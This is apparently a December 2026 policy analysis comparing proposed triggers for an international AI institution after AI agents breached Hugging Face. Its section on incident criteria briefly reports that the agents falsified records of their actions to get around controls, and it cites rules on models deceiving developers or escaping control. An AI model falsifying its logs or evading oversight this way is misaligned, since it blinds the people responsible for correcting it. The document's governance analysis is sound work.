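By early December, some twenty weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, governments had responded to the warnings with faster assessment, more talks, a promise about military decisions and a plan for the two leading powers, the United States and China, to alert each other. The alert plan is the most important of these steps because it would give the two countries a way to communicate during an incident. Countries that wanted common standards, shared incident reports or verification had only proposals. None of the steps in the table legally bound a state, whereas governments had adopted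 two conventions within five months of Chernobyl.

The breach at Hugging Face has more in common with Three Mile Island, which led to guidelines instead of treaties, so the outcome so far is about what one would expect. It supports the view that a warning makes existing bodies and contacts more active, but offers little evidence that a near miss is enough to make rival states accept inspection.

It is much too early to conclude that warnings never lead to heavier institutions. Suppose that incidents like these lead to a heavier institution half the time, and that when they do, it is equally likely to arrive in any month of the following two years. The chance of seeing nothing after four and a half months would still be about 91 per cent. Someone who began by thinking this view and the view that such warnings never work were equally likely would raise the probability of the second only from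 50 to about 52 per cent.

Nobody can say how much of the response the breaches caused, because company heads were also calling for rules, AI was improving quickly, and the two presidents had their own reasons to meet. American policy depended heavily on one president, and another might have responded differently to the same evidence. The episode is even weaker evidence of what governments would do if an AI system killed thousands of people, because the political pressure would be different.

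Governments will soon have more chances to act. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, and Geneva hosts the next AI summit in June of that year. If governments have agreed by then on a definition of an incident and a reporting deadline for the incident channel, the warnings of 2026 will have led to more than they had by December.

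## Proposed triggers for a stronger international AI institution

When AI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, no government was required to respond, because none had agreed in advance what such an event should trigger. Several officials and researchers have proposed such agreements. They are easiest to compare by asking what condition must be met, who measures it, who declares it met, what follows, and how the response ends.

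Proposals also differ in what a trigger would do. Some would use one to start building an institution, while others assume the institution exists and would use a trigger to call it into action. Because an institution takes time to build, a trigger for building one has to be met well before the danger arrives, whereas a trigger for an existing institution can require stronger evidence.

### The UN advisory body's condition

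The nearest thing to an official trigger is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body considered recommending an AI agency but decided against it. It thought the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation.

They also described what might change their minds. If the risks of AI "become more serious, and more concentrated", states might need to consider an institution with those powers. They suggested three possible thresholds:

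- the prospect of someone developing an AI system that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, a company or a state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024

The first threshold is low because it requires only a prospect. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel found that the conditions for losing control of an AI system had already occurred together outside a laboratory, and a government could reasonably argue that this meets the threshold. The Hugging Face breach did not meet the second threshold because OpenAI traced the agents to itself. The third threshold would now be awkward to apply because the American president uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

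Nobody has the job of deciding whether any of these thresholds has been met. The advisory body wanted the scientific panel to monitor developments and the policy dialogue to share information about incidents, but it left member states to decide whether to begin a formal process, in which they would only start to consider an institution. Its members recognized the danger in this, writing that AI systems are so fast and opaque that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge.

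### The leaders' call of September 2026

Two years later, leaders including Norway's prime minister and Finland's president asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

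The original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which also helped to found WAICO. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain's absence is odd, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

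Under this plan, governments would create the institution first and meet when a capability threshold was crossed, so they would not have to start building it then. But the leaders did not define the threshold, name anyone to measure it, or state what the governments would do when they met. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or merely publishing a list of approved methods.

This vagueness probably helped to win signatures, but it leaves the hardest part, agreeing on specific thresholds, undone. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Paris summit ended without any.

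There may also be no single institution to do the convening. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI is too varied and its politics too divided for one institution, and predicts a collection of overlapping bodies. If so, a body in one group of countries could declare that a model had crossed a threshold while a body in another group denied it.

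### If-then commitments

A threshold becomes a trigger only when someone attaches a consequence to it. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the same think tank, Holden Karnofsky describes a standard way to do this: if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when the danger will come can still support such a rule, because it depends on a condition rather than a date.

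Most leading AI companies have adopted thresholds that follow this pattern. Since each company judges its own models, it can also change its requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to do so if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an American AI regulator modelled on the aviation authority. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for dangers in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release or fine the company a share of its revenue. An international body could use the same two stages, with computing power as a crude measure for selecting models and more specific tests for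 deciding what happens to them.

Two stages are harder to game than one because a company has to get past both, and testers can keep changing the second. Whoever runs the scheme would still need the power to revise its numbers quickly.

Critics of if-then commitments have a more basic worry, which is that everyone will race up to the threshold and then discover that they cannot stop. Governments might behave in much the same way, treating a silent alarm as permission to do nothing. Suppose that without any trigger they have a 30 per cent chance of building an institution in time, and that once they agree on one they wait for it to fire. The trigger then improves matters only if

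chance that it fires in time × chance that governments keep their promise > 30 per cent

The trigger is worth having if the two chances are 60 and 80 per cent, which gives a combined chance of 48 per cent, but not if they are 40 and 60 per cent, which gives 24 per cent. Governments could improve the odds by beginning the cheap preparations on the day of the agreement and delaying only the expensive step until the trigger is met.

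### Deciding which incidents count

Other proposals use events instead of capabilities. In May 2026, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, presented criteria that a team at Arcadia Impact, a British organisation, had worked out. An official would put each incident through a series of questions:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Do the rules exclude it, as they might exclude military uses?
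3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries?
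8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that others share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the case goes straight to escalation, meaning that governments coordinate their response before anyone has confirmed harm. Otherwise the decision depends mostly on severity, which the team rates on a five-level scale where level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. An incident that reaches at least level 4 and spreads across borders also leads to escalation. A revealing near miss leads to an alert, in which governments share information, and the official discards the rest.

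Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked well for sudden events with an obvious cause, but less well for harm that builds up. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised fake images of people an hour, yet each image on its own might rate only 2 or 3 on the scale. The team escalated the case by judging the images together, but under the scale's numerical descriptions it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, so a stricter official might not have escalated it.

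The same people designed the criteria and chose the incidents, so the results are little help in judging how often the criteria would be right. They are more useful for finding faults in existing laws. California's law treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the company that lost the weights may never hear about such harm. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A single cut-off like this gives a company a reason to argue that the damage was only $900 million. The European Union's rules for financial firms are harder to evade because they use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

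One clause in the Californian law applies before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have met this condition. They found a way to falsify the records of their actions, according to Trager (2026), who directs research on international AI governance at Oxford.

Some harms never amount to an incident. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that treated this as an emergency would be active constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which record a normal level of fraud and react when losses rise well above it. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count.

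Countries may be able to agree on common definitions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that California, New York and China all require companies to report serious incidents, and that New York gives them about 72 hours. But agreeing on definitions does not guarantee a shared response. Just Security calls Grok an easy case, because no country protects sexual images of children, and argues that the global response failed anyway. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says participants at a meeting on AI incidents in Athens complained that response capacity exists only on paper.

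### Treaties kept in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, like Leicht, expect governments to move only after a crisis, but they want governments to prepare much more beforehand. Governments would settle a treaty's scope and main duties now and leave enforcement and cost for later. The text would come in modules, so that negotiators could pick the parts that fitted the crisis. American officials had similarly drafted a text to cut the use of HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

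Under this plan, each government would define its own triggers, which would automatically give it emergency powers to demand data from companies, temporarily restrict the use of a system and alert other countries. The AI safety institutes would get formal duties in a crisis and could send joint teams of experts. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and public scrutiny to limit these powers, but they do not list an end date as a requirement, and emergency powers without one tend to last beyond the emergency. The plan also relies on institutes whose purposes have diverged. The American one has moved from safety towards national security and competition with China, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*.

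A treaty held back until a crisis is no use if the crisis does irreparable harm. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this and call their approach "second-best", but argue that nothing better is politically possible. That may be true of a treaty on frontier AI, but it is a poor reason to wait for a disaster before using the parts that are ready. Governments could use the modules on incident reporting and joint expert teams after a near miss, and keep the ones on inspection in reserve.

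### Building without waiting

Haydn Belfield's *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025) proposes founding the institution without a trigger. The process starts with national rules that apply above a set amount of computing power. An international agency would then check that countries' rules were adequate, and a separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that failed the check. Belfield thinks these steps, each building on the last, could take years or decades, and that governments have already taken the first ones.

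Trager believes a useful body could exist within months. He proposes a standards organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which G7 leaders created with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Members would agree, for example, to ban the release of models that create serious biological risks, and to allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The organisation would check whether each country had put the standards into its laws, which anyone can read, rather than inspect companies. It would get further information from cloud computing providers and developers.

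In this proposal, the trigger applies to one country at a time. If a country falls short, the organisation lists it, and members stop trading AI technology with it until it improves. Trager's examples of what members could withhold are the Netherlands' chip-making machines, Germany's optics and South Korea's memory chips.

Trager's comparison with finance is weakest on enforcement. He acknowledges that banks avoid countries on the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist partly because they fear losing the relationships they need to clear dollars, so the system depends on American power. An AI organisation without the United States would have to put pressure on the country that designs most of the best chips. China already cannot buy the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines, so it has less to lose from being listed. Trager thinks both countries would probably join if their trading partners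 did. He is more convincing on how quickly such a body could be founded than on how quickly it would have an effect, since the task force published its first list eleven years after it was founded.

Controlling access to customers might work better than controlling access to parts. According to a summary by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union require testing and independent audits for entry to their combined markets. American companies want those customers, so they would have a reason to comply whatever Washington's position on global rules.

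The US government may prefer a body of its own. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American-led standards body, also on a financial model. If that body were set up before an international one, other countries might adopt its standards without having had a say in them.

### A treaty before any alarm

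Some people think the evidence already justifies strict limits. The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to slow AI development so that superintelligence does not arrive before 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and members would track AI chips to check compliance.

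Some proposals set a condition for lifting limits on AI instead of a trigger for imposing them. A public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. This reverses the burden of proof, because a lack of evidence would keep development banned, whereas under an ordinary trigger it would let development continue. Companies would therefore gain nothing by withholding evidence. But a standard as high as scientific consensus might never be met, even if the danger turned out to be small.

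The main objection is that the limits might bind only one side. Former KAIST president Lee warns in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that the balance could quickly reverse if Washington slowed down while Beijing raced ahead. He also suspects that some companies favour restraint because it protects their lead. A treaty can address the first problem by suspending each side's duties whenever it cannot confirm that the other is complying. This requires verification that can catch cheating before the cheater gains an advantage. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

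A proposal published in The Korea Times puts the slowdown first and the institution later. The slowdown would allow time to build checks against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and a system for monitoring incidents. Voluntary promises between companies would lead to binding rules and eventually an international enforcement body. But a slowdown between rivals needs some of those checks from the start, so this order could work only if the first slowdown were modest enough for each side to accept the risk of being cheated.

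### A fund with its own trigger

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thought that sharing the benefits of AI should begin without waiting for a warning sign. It recommended a global fund that would give poorer countries shared computing power, data and testing tools. The fund would not try to buy the scarce equipment that even rich countries struggle to get, but a fairly small sum could pay for training modest models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. Governments, companies, charities, civil society and UN agencies would sit on its board, and the advisory body hoped the fund would finance its first projects within six months of being created.

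Its condition is that countries qualify if they lack computing capacity and cannot afford to obtain it. The advisory body did not set a numerical threshold or explain when support should stop. Gavi, which it names as a model, does both. Countries qualify for help with vaccines if their average income is below a set level, and they pay a growing share of the cost once they rise above it. An AI fund could do the same with a measure such as the price of computing time relative to national income.

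Membership conditions also matter. Perfil notes that the Global Partnership on AI requires members to endorse principles that many of them did not help write. WAICO has no such requirement, so it is the obvious alternative for a country that finds this insulting.

### The proposals compared

A dash marks a question that the proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | Condition | Who measures | Who declares | What follows | How it ends |
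|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency considered by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | More serious and concentrated risks | UN scientific panel | Member states | They consider an agency | – |
| Leaders' call | A model crosses a capability threshold | – | – | States meet | – |
| Karnofsky's if-then commitments | A model has a stated capability | Company at first | Company at first | Protections or delay | Protections are ready |
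| Arcadia Impact criteria | Loss of control, or severe harm across borders | Whoever holds the data | – | Joint response or alert | – |
| Chatham House plan | Conditions that each state defines | National institutes | National governments | Emergency powers, draft treaties | – |
| Trager's standards body | A country's rules fall short | The body | The body | Trade restrictions | The country improves |
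| Ban on superintelligence | None | – | – | Development stops | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Global fund for AI | A country lacks computing power | – | The fund's board | Computing power, data, tools | – |

People who design triggers usually think hard about the condition, but much less about who would have the authority to declare it met or when the response should stop.

### An illustration with three levels

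The illustrative scheme below fills in every column, but nobody has proposed it. Its conditions were written with hindsight, so the dates show how such rules work but cannot show that these particular rules would catch the next danger.

| Level | Condition | Who declares | What follows | Stand-down | Date on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | A leading developer adds safeguards because a model has reached one of its own capability thresholds, or may have | The network of AI institutes, automatically | Members see the test results in confidence and pay a team to draft a treaty and try out inspections | Twelve months without a new case | 22 May 2025 |
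| 2. Investigate | AI agents break into an outside organisation's systems without a person directing the attack | One official with a single fixed term | The company preserves its records and answers questions, and all members get a warning | Six months, unless the official publishes reasons to renew | Late July 2026 |
| 3. Inspect | A developer puts a model at its highest capability threshold while level 2 is in force | Two-thirds of members | The treaty opens for signature, and inspectors start work in states that accept them provisionally | Two years, unless members renew; staff and records remain | Condition met on 1 September 2026 |

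Level 1 would have fired when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against its use in making weapons. Anthropic had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI's first High rating for biology, two months later, was also a precaution. Both cases would count only because Level 1 includes the words "or may have". If Anthropic had known that extra safeguards would start an international process, it might have hesitated to add them, which is a good reason to keep Level 1's requirements light.

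New cases in July 2025, February 2026 and September 2026 would have kept level 1 active throughout, making it a permanent programme in practice. Governments might as well have funded the preparatory team from the beginning, without a trigger.

Level 2 would not have fired in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage, because people were directing the attack. An incident of this kind met the Arcadia Impact criteria for escalation. Level 2 would have fired in late July 2026, once OpenAI had linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach. If the rule had also required confirmation from the UN's scientific panel, it would not have fired until 21 September. Even the July date is late, because the breach of an Australian government website had happened in June and was still undisclosed.

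The condition for level 3 was met within about six weeks, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber. It is doubtful that this would have led to any action. In November, a much milder text on AI won 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against it at the UN (79 to 57), short of two-thirds. A smaller club of the countries behind the September call might easily have reached two-thirds, but its inspectors would have had no right to enter an American or Chinese laboratory.

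The condition for level 3 was met just over 15 months after the condition for level 1. If governments had started building an inspectorate at level 1 and it took two years, it would still have been almost nine months from opening when level 3 was reached. If preparation had cut the building time to one year, the inspectorate would have been ready in May 2026, two months before the breach. If they had started only at level 3, a two-year build would last until September 2028.
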